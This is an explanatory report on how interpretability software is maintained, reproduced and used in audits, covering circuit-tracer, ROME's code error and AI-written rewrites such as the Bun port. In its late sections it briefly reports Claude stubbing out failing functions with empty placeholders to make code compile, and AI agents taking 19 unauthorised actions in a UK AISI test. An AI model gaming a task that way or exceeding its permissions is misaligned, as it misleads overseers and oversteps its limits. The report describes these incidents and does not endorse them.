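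Interpretability code is probably rarely lost altogether, because most of it is on GitHub. In the biology study, 97.6% of GitHub links still worked, compared with 70.3% of links to ordinary websites. In *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?*, Alrashedy and Binjahlan (2023) found that only four of 309 repositories researchers had released with their own papers were missing. But many of those researchers never replied when people reported faults. A later researcher can usually download the old code but may get no help running it.

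### How often machine learning code still runs

Code from machine learning papers often doesn't run. *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a study by Olszewski and colleagues, who examined 750 machine learning papers from leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. More than half of the nearly 300 sets of code and data did not run, and only a fraction of the rest produced the expected results.

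*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) gives more detail on causes, drawn from studies that applied OpenAI's language models to software engineering. Eighteen of the studies seemed fit to reproduce, but only five were, and none of those five reproduced completely. Six of the 18 had problems with dependency versions, often because the authors had not recorded them. Five had other faults in their code.

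OpenAI had also withdrawn some of the models. Interpretability researchers mostly avoid that problem because they study models they can download and keep. But they also run into unrecorded tool versions. Even if a tool is still maintained, an experiment can be hard to rerun when nobody knows which of the tool's many releases produced the original result.

The supply of code may also be shrinking. *Position* (2026) reports that the share of accepted papers with accessible code has recently fallen at leading machine learning and computer vision conferences, even though papers with code receive twice as many citations on average.

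### Rerunning interpretability papers

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a survey of interpretability code, but it covers only 30 mechanistic interpretability projects. Ten were published repositories by human researchers, and 20 were the work of an AI agent. Another AI agent reran the code and completed a checklist, which a human expert also completed separately. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check.

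That figure overstates the problem. A project passed a check only if it passed in three separate runs, and one of the checks was for repetitive code, which doesn't stop anyone from reproducing a result. The AI and the human experts agreed on that check in only 30–40% of cases. Across the whole checklist, which also covered the reasoning in each paper, the ten published repositories passed 78.9% of checks on average.

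One of the published repositories, for a method of erasing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two sets of experiments described in its paper. Another, on how models keep track of characters' beliefs, included a notebook that would not open because of a missing curly bracket. These faults look like mistakes in the release rather than effects of age. At least one repository also had an "API compatibility issue", which a change in a dependency can cause. The human experts spent an average of 3.35 hours on each published repository, including time spent testing whether its findings applied elsewhere.

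A single replication shows the work involved more clearly. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2024 study of how models handle a conflict between a learned fact and a false statement in the prompt. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model may complete with "Apple" or "Google".

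The original code was available, but it was spread over several branches of the repository, and many scripts needed "significant modifications" to work. Dotsinski and colleagues fixed coding errors that had caused mismatched results, and rewrote the plotting scripts in another programming language. They also found that GPT-2 small answered only 5,179 of the dataset's 10,000 prompts correctly before the false statement was added, although the original paper said the model answered all of them correctly.

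They reproduced the main findings once they filtered the data. The paper's scripts had caused the trouble, while TransformerLens, the library those scripts used, still worked. It let them repeat the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the attention heads were much less specialised. If TransformerLens had been abandoned, they would have had to replace it before testing the newer model.

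*[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce a method for explaining image models, this time with no usable scripts to repair. The original paper listed no official repository, so the replicators started from a notebook in one author's account. They later learned that the notebook was outdated, and they had to guess parts of the experiment. They had no trouble with the older methods they needed for comparison, so age was not the problem here either.

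These cases suggest that poor releases hinder replicators at least as much as abandonment does. But the papers were mostly recent, and none of the replicators had to work without the main library. There is much less evidence about what happens five years after a library's last update.

### One circuit, several scores

Even when researchers can repeat an experiment, they may not get a comparable number. The "Mary and John" example from the start of this report belongs to a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a set of connected parts that does most of the computation for a task, and this one contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a library for finding circuits, calls IOI the most replicated task in circuit research.

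A search found no replication that reports trouble running the original IOI code. Later teams mostly wrote their own versions, and their results are hard to reconcile. In the original paper, the full model preferred the right name by 3.56 points, and the circuit alone kept 87% of this preference. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the full model preferred the right name by 4.11 points, and a reconstruction of the same circuit preferred it by 3.24, or 79% as much.

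Later papers report different success rates for GPT-2 small on the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%, while *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports about 99%. They probably used different prompts or scoring rules.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such details matter. To test a circuit, a researcher disables everything outside it and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains. Disabling a part means replacing its activations, which a researcher can reasonably do in several ways. The new values can be averages or come from another sentence, they can replace a part's whole output or only its connections to particular other parts, and the replacement can happen at every word or only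 at some. Depending on these choices, the score for the IOI circuit could be above 100% or below 0%. The seven earlier papers that Miller et al. compared had each used a different combination.

The score also depends on whether the researcher averages across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 points on one prompt and by 1 point on another, while the circuit alone scores 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the preference. But if the researcher calculates the percentage for each prompt first, the results are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original IOI paper averaged first. A replicator who calculated the percentages first would get a different score for the same circuit, even with identical activations.

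Working code specifies all these details, but someone with only the paper has to reconstruct them and may get them wrong without noticing. This is partly an inference, because Miller and colleagues measured what happens when the details change, not how often researchers change them because the old code is unusable.

### Switching to another toolkit

The obvious replacement for an abandoned tool is another with the same function. In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023) tested whether such tools give the same answer. They chose the infidelity metric because four of the 17 toolkits they reviewed included it, more than included any other metric.

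Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts a model's behaviour, so lower scores are better. The explanation gives each pixel of an image a weight, and the weights should predict how much the model's output changes when the pixels change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes over random alterations to the image. In symbols, it is the average of (I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))², where x is the image, I is the alteration, Φ is the list of weights and f is the model's output.

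Le and colleagues took one image of a handwritten digit, explained the model's answer with three methods, and scored each explanation using the metric's original code and three of the toolkits, all with their default settings. They left out the fourth toolkit because it did not specify the data format it needed and would have required major changes.

| Program | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
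|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

Le and colleagues attribute the gaps to the different ways the toolkits alter the image by default. These differences could matter so much because the formula squares the error. If an explanation predicts a change of 3 and the output changes by 2, the squared error is 1. If the alteration is ten times as large and both changes grow in proportion, they become 30 and 20, and the squared error is 100.

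All four programs ranked the methods in the same order, so a researcher who only wanted to know which method was best could have used any of them. But the size of the gaps between methods differed between programs. Saliency scored about eight times as high as Integrated Gradients in the original code, 216 times as high in Quantus and 1.3 times as high in Captum.

The experiment used a single image and did not test whether the toolkits would agree more closely with matching settings. The problem can arise even when no program is abandoned, but abandonment forces people to switch toolkits. Someone who switches in the middle of a project can't compare the new scores with the old ones unless they also copy the old settings.

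### Writing the same software again

Researchers often rewrite methods, as happened in circuit discovery. Researchers found the IOI circuit largely by hand. In 2023, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, a program that works backwards through a model, disables one connection at a time and keeps those that matter. In the paper's IOI example, ACDC found nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the original circuit.

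Miller and colleagues then wrote their own version of ACDC as part of a new library, AutoCircuit. It was much faster than the official code, at least on the tiny two-layer model they used for the comparison, and it supported several ways of disabling connections. By July 2026 there was at least a third version, in the library presented in *CircuitKIT*, which implements ACDC and five other methods and checks them against the IOI circuit.

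AutoCircuit leaves out two kinds of connection that the official code counts, so the number of connections in a circuit isn't directly comparable between the two programs. Miller and colleagues had to compare proportions instead.

The rewrite also corrected an unfair test. The ACDC paper had tried three discovery methods on small artificial models whose correct circuits were known, and all three seemed to miss parts of those circuits. The answer key listed the connections that mattered when activations were replaced with zeros, but the methods replaced them with activations from other inputs. After Miller and colleagues corrected the key and adapted two of the methods to work on individual connections, all three found the circuits perfectly.

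More recent work looks for circuits made of the features that SAEs and similar networks extract. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library for finding these circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with two billion for earlier open software. The library uses TransformerLens or NNsight to reach a model's internals, so its developers did not have to rewrite that part. They had to write the circuit-finding algorithm from scratch because no public version existed when they began. The research group EleutherAI released another version at about the same time.

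Abandonment doesn't explain all of this duplication. Speed, extra features and academic credit are plausible reasons to rewrite ACDC, and none of these papers reports that anyone rewrote it because the official code had stopped working. Some of the work was research, since nobody could have known in 2023 which version of the method would be most useful.

Repeating the same repairs is harder to justify. *ReproBridge* (2026) observes that when someone gets an old machine learning experiment to run, the decisions that made it work often stay in private conversations or command history. The next person has to investigate the same problems. Shared fixes, like nnterp's for the change in Transformers 4.54, avoid some of this repeated work, but only while someone maintains the library.

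### When rewriting finds a mistake

Rewriting a tool can reveal errors that reusing it would preserve. One example is ROME, a method that changes one fact in a language model by adjusting the weights of a single layer. Researchers found that certain edits broke the whole model, which might then repeat one word over and over. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) called this "a fundamental limitation of ROME".

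Two months later, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the problem to the published code. ROME represents the prompt for a fact by a list of numbers called a key. To make an edit work for different phrasings, it averages the keys for several versions of the prompt, each with different random text added. The paper's formula uses this average key, k, throughout. The code used k in some places and the key for the plain prompt, k°, in others:

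- Paper: Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)
- Code: Δ = (v − Wk°) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

Here Δ is the change to the weights, W is the old weights, v is the output the layer should now give, and C is a matrix calculated in advance from the keys of other text.

The paper's formula divides by a product of k with itself, which is always positive and is small only if k is small. The code divides by a product of two different keys, which can be close to zero. For example, if we ignore C and set k to (1, 0) and k° to (0.01, 1), the paper's divisor is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, while the code's is 1 × 0.01 + 0 × 1 = 0.01. Other things being equal, the code would change the weights 100 times as much.

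Gupta and colleagues wrote a version that used the average key throughout. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, a model with six billion adjustable numbers, its overall editing score was 80.2, compared with 57.5 for the original code. The model still got gradually worse as edits accumulated, which is a limitation of ROME itself, but the sudden collapses came from the original code.

Maintaining the original code would not, on its own, have exposed this error, but Gupta's team needed that code to find it. They first looked for the cause of the collapses in the method's mathematics and found nothing, then compared the formula with the code. A new version written from the paper alone would probably have worked better than the original, but the team would not have known why. Rewriting a tool is most informative when the old version still runs and researchers can compare the two.

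A finding can also outlast its software. Several programs have recovered parts of the IOI circuit, which is better evidence for it than rerunning the original code, since a rerun would repeat any mistakes. The contextual decomposition paper, for example, used a different method and found most of the same heads, although at one step it found head 10 in layer 5 where the original had head 9 in layer 6. The agreement is not fully independent, because the paper followed part of the original analysis and everyone who tests a new method on IOI knows roughly what it should find.

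### Why so many papers study weak models

Research that never happens is the hardest loss to measure. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked for signs of it in 184 interpretability papers from a 2024 review of the field. For each paper, they recorded the MMLU score of the largest downloadable model it studied. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better ones were available for download.

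Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure barriers may partly explain the gap. That is plausible, but they had just built NNsight and a service for running experiments on large models, so they had an interest in this explanation. The survey records what researchers studied but not why they studied it. Some of the scores are also estimates, because not every model had a published result.

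Computing cost explains at least part of the gap. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory, spread over many graphics processors. GPT-2 small needs about a quarter of a gigabyte and runs on an ordinary laptop. Better software can make the large model easier to use, and a shared service can divide the cost of the processors among many users, but neither eliminates that cost.

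Small models are also convenient for scientific reasons. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses GPT-2 because it is a "classical model" for circuit research, and uses tasks that others have already studied so that the comparison is fair. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* chose IOI partly because its answers are single word fragments, which are easy to score, and because earlier papers had already described the circuit. *CircuitKIT* used GPT-2 small because researchers first found the IOI circuit there, and because it was the only model size at which all six discovery methods fitted comfortably in memory.

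These three papers are from 2026, when TransformerLens already supported at least 200 models, so a lack of working software probably did not force the choice of GPT-2. But all three are about circuits, where researchers have unusually strong reasons to keep returning to one old model, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the field.

A search found no newer survey like the one by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. Repeating it would require a different threshold, because small models have improved so much since 2023 that many now score above 40%. The share of papers using models below the old threshold could fall sharply even if researchers still used the smallest models they could find.

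Hanna and colleagues make the clearest claim that missing software held back a line of research. They divide the study of feature circuits into four steps: training SAEs or similar networks, finding the circuit, displaying it, and changing activations to test it. Several libraries covered training, but only one covered finding circuits, and not all of the existing software worked together. They write that, as a result, many papers used the trained networks but work that assembled features into circuits was "scarce".

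They didn't count the papers, and they were introducing a library that filled this gap. The later steps may also have attracted less work because they were newer and harder. Still, the missing-software explanation can be tested in a way the 184-paper survey cannot. If missing software was the main obstacle, the number of papers on feature circuits should have risen faster after the library's release in 2025 than the number on other uses of SAEs.

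Such a test would measure the effect of gaining a new tool, which may differ from the effect of losing an old one. Researchers who lose a tool already know how to ask the question and have earlier results to build on, so they may be more willing to write a replacement. A student who joins the field afterwards has neither advantage and may choose a topic that has working software instead.

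## Can labs and outside auditors rely on shared tools?

AI companies can write their own interpretability tools, so they don't have to rely on shared ones. Outside auditors usually can't write their own, but companies seldom give them enough access to their most advanced models to use even shared tools. For now, the state of shared tools matters most for models that anyone can download.

### Inside the companies

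Anthropic built its own tool because its models no longer fit on a single computer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *Garcon* that ordinary hooks work well for a small model in a notebook, but that there was no obvious way to use them on a model spread over several machines. Garcon runs the model on a server, and researchers connect to it and attach hooks. Because the hooks also run on the server, a researcher looking for the ten texts, out of millions, that most strongly activate a neuron doesn't have to download everything else.

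Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code, though it drew heavily on Anthropic's other software. By December 2021 the company used it for almost all of its interpretability work, even on small models. Anthropic published the design and offered to advise other labs, but Elhage and colleagues warned that the code was closely tied to Anthropic's own models and computers. This dependence would be a drawback in a public software library, but it matters less inside one company, where the people who change the model can talk to the people who maintain the tool.

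That description is almost five years old, and Anthropic has since made interpretability part of how it checks new models. In the system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes trying SAE features, attribution graphs, and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) as practical tools. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals, which covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and the internal representations behind destructive actions.

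Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these analyses without access to the models. Readers have to trust both the company's account of the results and the private software that produced them.

Outside groups depend more on public libraries. The 2025 Manifund comment that counted more than 500 public repositories using TransformerLens listed METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, among the organisations behind them. A search found no newer count. The comment doesn't mention what METR, Apollo Research or Redwood Research used the library for, so it is evidence that safety organisations do research with TransformerLens, but not that they audit companies' models with it.

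### A company method made public

On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released one of its methods as circuit-tracer, the circuit-finding library discussed in the last section. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the code to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in its fellowship programme who were mentored by two Anthropic researchers. Decode Research, the group behind SAELens, added the method to Neuronpedia so people could use it without programming.

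The library draws an attribution graph, a diagram of how features inside a model influenced each other and the model's next word. It relies on transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate the parts of the model called MLPs while using only a few features at a time. If h is the input to one of these parts, the transcoder computes

- features: z = f(W₁h + b₁)
- imitation of the output: W₂z + b₂

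where f keeps the features from going negative, and training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The imitation is never perfect. The graph includes the difference between the real output and the imitation as an "error node", which stands for whatever the features fail to explain.

Hanna and colleagues tried the library on Gemma-2, a Google model with two billion parameters, using the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained features for Texas, which suggested that the model first worked out the state and then its capital. To test this, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their usual value. The most likely answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%.

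That is good evidence that these features can control the answer, but weaker evidence about how the model normally reaches it, because the experiment pushed the features far outside their usual range.

In the February 2026 notes for version 0.4.0, Hanna and colleagues announced that circuit-tracer was now officially part of Decode Research. Hanna, the project's first developer, kept working on it after the move. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, credit Hanna with an April update that let the library use transcoders trained by researchers at Meta.

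Ready-made transcoders exist for only a few open models. Hanna and colleagues list Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 (1 billion), Qwen-3 (up to 14 billion), OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion) and Gemma-3 (up to 27 billion). Claude is not among them, although Anthropic developed the method on its own models. To draw a graph for Claude, an outsider would need the model's weights and a transcoder for every MLP. Training the transcoders requires recording Claude's activations on a large amount of text, and the finished transcoders are often much larger than the model they imitate.

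### Would circuit-tracer do for an audit?

An auditor needs more from a tool than a researcher does, since a company may dispute the findings and a regulator may ask about them years later. The tool has to work on the model under test and have a known error rate. The auditor also needs a version that doesn't change, someone to repair faults, and a way to run the same analysis again.

| Requirement | How circuit-tracer does |
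|---|---|
| Works on the model under test | Yes for the listed open models; otherwise someone must first train transcoders |
| Known error | Partly: each graph shows what the features leave unexplained, but not how often a conclusion drawn from it is wrong |
| Fixed version | Yes, but the version number alone may not identify the code |
| Repair of faults | Good up to April 2026 |
| Can be rerun later | Only if the auditor saves everything the analysis used |

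The error nodes are more than most tools offer, but they don't measure everything the method misses. Circuit-tracer treats the model's attention, which determines how information moves between words, as fixed while it calculates the graph. This makes the influence of one feature on another exact and quick to compute, but the graph often doesn't show why the model attended to one word instead of another. OpenMOSS, another research group, has extended the method to cover attention. In April 2026 Lin and colleagues added that version to Neuronpedia for Qwen3-1.7B, which is much smaller than the largest model on circuit-tracer's list.

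Until version 0.3.1, released on 14 January 2026, circuit-tracer also miscalculated the error nodes for transcoders with a "skip connection", a direct route from input to output that bypasses the features. It left this route out when it calculated the error. Suppose the real output is 10, the features account for 6 and the skip connection for 3. The true error is 1, but the library would have calculated 4, so 40% of the output would have seemed unexplained instead of 10%. Hanna and colleagues warned that the fault affected graphs of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made with such transcoders.

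Support for Gemma 3 had arrived only six days earlier, so the repair was quick. An auditor would still have had to know about the repair and redraw every graph made before it. A company that disliked the findings could reasonably ask whether the auditor had done so.

A tool's version number doesn't always identify its code. Before February 2026, the version number inside the circuit-tracer package did not always match the release number. The package on PyPI credits Hanna and colleagues, but PyPI's build record shows that it was built from a copy of the repository under a personal account, Caerii, rather than from Decode Research's repository. The two repositories may well contain the same code, though an auditor who ran `pip install circuit-tracer` would have to compare them to be sure. The auditor should also record the exact commit as well as the version.

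Rerunning an analysis later takes the most preparation. A script for a Gemma 3 chat model that worked in January could stop with an error after circuit-tracer 0.4.0, which began requiring prompts to open with the model's usual markers for a user's turn. Version 0.4.1 moved to NNsight 0.6.1, and by November NNsight had reached 0.8.4. By default, circuit-tracer uses the older TransformerLens model class, and the TransformerLens developers plan to remove that class's loading function. The transcoders must be downloaded separately, many of them from the Hugging Face accounts of Hanna or other individuals.

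Circuit-tracer's developers fixed faults quickly, explained them in public and, from January 2026, tested that its TransformerLens and NNsight versions gave identical results. But an auditor who wanted to defend a 2026 finding in 2031 would have to save the code, its dependencies, the model and the transcoders at the time of the finding, because they couldn't count on anyone else to do it.

### What the records should contain

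Owotogbe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about robustness tools, most of which were inactive when they looked. They propose that whenever a test result supports a decision about safety, security or legal compliance, the record should include:

- the repository's address, with the exact commit or release
- the date of the test and the settings used
- the dependencies and the supported version of the machine learning framework
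- known limitations
- whether the tool was active, inactive or archived, with the date someone checked and the rule they applied

They also recommend saving the whole software environment, for example in a container, which packages a program with the software it needs. Organisations that rely on a tool should plan how to replace it or support it themselves.

Readers of an audit report that names only "circuit-tracer" can't tell whether the January fault affected its graphs. They could see that it did if the report also listed version 0.3.0, a run date of 10 January 2026, and Gemma 3 with skip transcoders. For circuit-tracer, the record would also have to name the set of transcoders, because the current list has three sets for Gemma 2, and each can divide the same activations into different features.

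Maintenance status is probably the least useful entry, since circuit-tracer was actively maintained when its error nodes were wrong. The entry is more useful when it shows that a tool is unmaintained, because nobody may be looking for faults. Owotogbe and colleagues based the overall proposal on their survey, but didn't test whether auditors who keep such records make fewer mistakes.

### What the law asks for

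Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the comparable laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Once a year, an independent auditor checks whether each company has complied with this part of the law, including whether it follows its own framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI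 Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The audit provision does not mention interpretability, activations or any other kind of technical evidence. An auditor could meet its terms by reading documents and interviewing staff. The auditor's report must describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed, but the provision leaves the choice of methods to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

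If a company's framework committed it to examining a model's internals before release, the auditor would still have to check that it had done so. The auditor might be able to do this by reading the company's results, without running any interpretability tools. Companies also have some reason not to promise more than they must.

The law gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work. It's unclear whether that could include a model's weights, but the case for including them would be stronger if the framework relied on interpretability. Companies may forbid auditors to copy or remove materials and require them to work on the premises. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they make it harder to repeat an analysis independently. The company must keep the full audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, but the audit provision doesn't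 require anyone to keep the software used to produce it.

Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that some people read the EU's AI Act and the code that accompanies it as implying a need for independent auditors. That interpretation leaves open whether anyone has to look inside a model.

### Inspect and its backers

Software for testing a model's behaviour has much stronger support. In May 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Inspect*, a framework for giving models tasks and scoring the results. In 2026, UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* counted more than 240 contributors and over 200 ready-made tests in a companion project, Inspect Evals. A METR engineer describes Inspect there as "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations.

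Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the disadvantages as less control over the design, slower changes, and perhaps weeks of work to move existing tests. Apollo switched partly because Inspect's developers often answered difficult questions within hours, and because it trusted them to maintain the software "for at least a few years", which few developers of interpretability libraries could promise.

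UK AISI lists "interpretability tooling" among the features that attracted Apollo to Inspect. Apollo was more cautious in its own post, writing that it expected Inspect to add tools for interpretability-based tests in future. Its decision to switch therefore shows that auditors wanted these tools, but not that Inspect already had them.

Even with government backing, Inspect's companion project was short of staff. According to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from the autumn of 2025, UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and METR all used the project, sometimes to test models before release. Arcadia Impact, which maintained it under contract to UK AISI, asked for the equivalent of three full-time staff instead of one and a half, but got 1.2 because of budget limits and a tax change.

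Users of interpretability tools would recognize the faults it reported. An update to a Hugging Face dependency had broken some tests, and other changes could alter results without anyone noticing. Users did not fully trust the tests and repeated each other's quality checks. Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 to cover the gap, and private donors on Manifund, including Neel Nanda, helped provide it.

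The project survived and more than doubled its number of tests. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* shows that the London nonprofit now maintains it and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance, though others can still report faults. Inspect seems less dependent on one person than most interpretability tools. Its creator, JJ Allaire, is now a founder at Meridian Labs, but UK AISI continues to build on the software.

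Part of Inspect's advantage comes from testing behaviour. Most behavioural tests need only a model's public interface, so they are easier to maintain and also work on closed models. An interpretability library with the same budget would need more repairs and have access to fewer models.

### Access comes first, except for open models

Many people who write about audits see access as the main obstacle. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. Brundage and 47 co-authors (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. According to Fortune, companies today allow some third-party testing with limited access,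 which resembles the lowest level.

Even that access depends on the company. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld a new model from the British government's tests in 2026. Anthropic had also paused some outside cybersecurity tests after AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in a UK AISI test. It still let METR test Claude Fable 5.1, and reports that METR's findings agreed with Anthropic's own view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research.

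The argument is right about closed models. An auditor who could only exchange text with Claude would have no activations to study, even if every public interpretability tool worked perfectly, so the abandonment of a public library barely affects that auditor today.

Access alone would not be enough, though. An auditor allowed into a company would have to work with an unfamiliar architecture and private code, without public transcoders. The easiest solution would be to borrow the company's tools, but then the audit's measurements would depend on the company being audited. The auditor could check those tools by running them on an open model and comparing the results with those from a public library, if a working one existed.

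TransformerLens might eventually give labs and auditors another way to share tools. In the 2025 appeal on Manifund, its developers said TransformerBridge could load any PyTorch model once someone had written a configuration file, and mentioned research in "closed environments" as one use. An auditor could then bring a tool that outsiders had already tested. A search found no example of this in an audit.

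With open models, access isn't an obstacle, so the limits of the tools are easier to see. Anyone can download the weights of models far larger than 27 billion parameters, but circuit-tracer has no ready-made transcoders for them. When Hanna and colleagues described the library in November 2025, it also required the whole model to fit on one graphics processor. They noted that nobody had yet used circuits to study refusals or jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) systematically. These gaps exist because nobody had built the missing parts, not because anyone had abandoned them. But whoever builds them will probably build on TransformerLens or NNsight, and will need those libraries to keep working.

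## Does it still matter if AI can write a replacement?

Abandonment of small tools matters much less than it did a few years ago, because an AI agent (a language model that writes and runs code on its own) can often build a new tool more easily than a person could repair the old one. But someone still has to check that the new tool measures what it should, and in interpretability that is often harder than building it.

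### The case for disposable tools

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote on Neuronpedia's blog that building an interpretability tool or getting started on research was often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They didn't publish any costs, but the estimate is believable for a small program. If a new tool costs less than an hour of a researcher's time, losing most of the tools that are abandoned each year does little harm. A student who takes a job can leave the code behind, and donors don't need to worry about who will maintain it.

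Agents can also repair code that stops with an error. In the agent-run projects that Bai and colleagues examined, agents often ran into mismatched array shapes or missing names early on. They then inspected the arrays, listed the available names, and fixed the code. A human maintainer would do much the same after a Transformers update.

AI may also make it easier to add new models to TransformerLens. In April, Larson announced a plan in which a contributor would supply the name of a Hugging Face architecture and Claude would generate the foundation of an adapter for it. Larson hopes to automate the whole job eventually.

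AI can rewrite large programs too. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The old version had 535,496 lines of code. One engineer supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time, and after 11 days the new version passed all of Bun's tests. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year.

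Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and so had a reason to present the project favourably, but the result is in use, including in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The project cost about 31 cents a line. At that rate, porting a 10,000-line interpretability tool would cost about $3,100. That is less than the cost of three weeks of Meyer's work on TransformerLens at the price in the 2025 appeal.

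### Bun had a million checks

Bun already had a very thorough test suite, which could run on both the old and new versions because it was written in TypeScript, a language neither version was written in. Willison (2026) calls this "a crucial enabling factor". The suite made more than a million separate checks on each of the three systems for which Sumner gives figures, and the team did not skip or delete any tests.

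Claude needed those checks. When Sumner told it to get the code to compile, it replaced some functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Sumner changed the instructions for the AI reviewers, and the problem stopped within hours. If it hadn't, the tests would probably have caught many of the missing functions.

Although every test passed, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the step ran for developers but not for users. In another, a leftover temporary value cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000.

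Tests like Bun's can check part of an interpretability tool's job, such as whether it leaves a model's output unchanged or applies a hook to every prompt in a batch. But no test suite can include the true importance of an attention head that nobody has studied. An agent that repeated the mistake behind the Transformers 4.54 fault might report an effect of 0.05 instead of 0.40, and the error could go unnoticed because 0.05 is an ordinary result.

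Researchers can sometimes build a test with known answers. SynthSAEBench, which David Chanin added to SAELens, contains 16,000 artificial features, so researchers can measure how many of them an SAE recovers. Chanin has let Claude try to improve SAEs on this benchmark without supervision. This is a good use of code that AI can write quickly, but an SAE that does well on artificial features may still do badly on a real model, where nobody knows all the features.

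### How well agents reproduce papers

In the same blog post, Lin and colleagues featured MechInterp-Replication, an attempt to make AI-run replications routine. Zach Goldfine built it while learning interpretability from the ARENA course. It is a harness, meaning code and instructions that guide an agent through a task, and it can run on a MacBook. A user asks an agent such as Claude Code to replicate a paper on an open model, then submits the results to a shared repository.

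Goldfine first used the harness on an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reported directions in the model's activations that correspond to emotions and influence its behaviour. The harness produced a draft replication on six open models with one to nine billion parameters. Lin and colleagues hoped it would later produce code and notebooks as well as data and text, so others could quickly rerun the work. They also wanted someone to compare its results with human replications. The draft shows that an agent can complete a replication, but that comparison is needed to tell how often it gets one right.

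Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy more directly in *Mechanist*. They gave three AI systems the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and asked the systems to design and run experiments to test those claims. Three human experts scored the work.

The team's own system, Mechanist, scored between 83% and 92% on each of four measures: use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. Claude Code scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower. These scores measure the quality of the work, not the share of findings reproduced.

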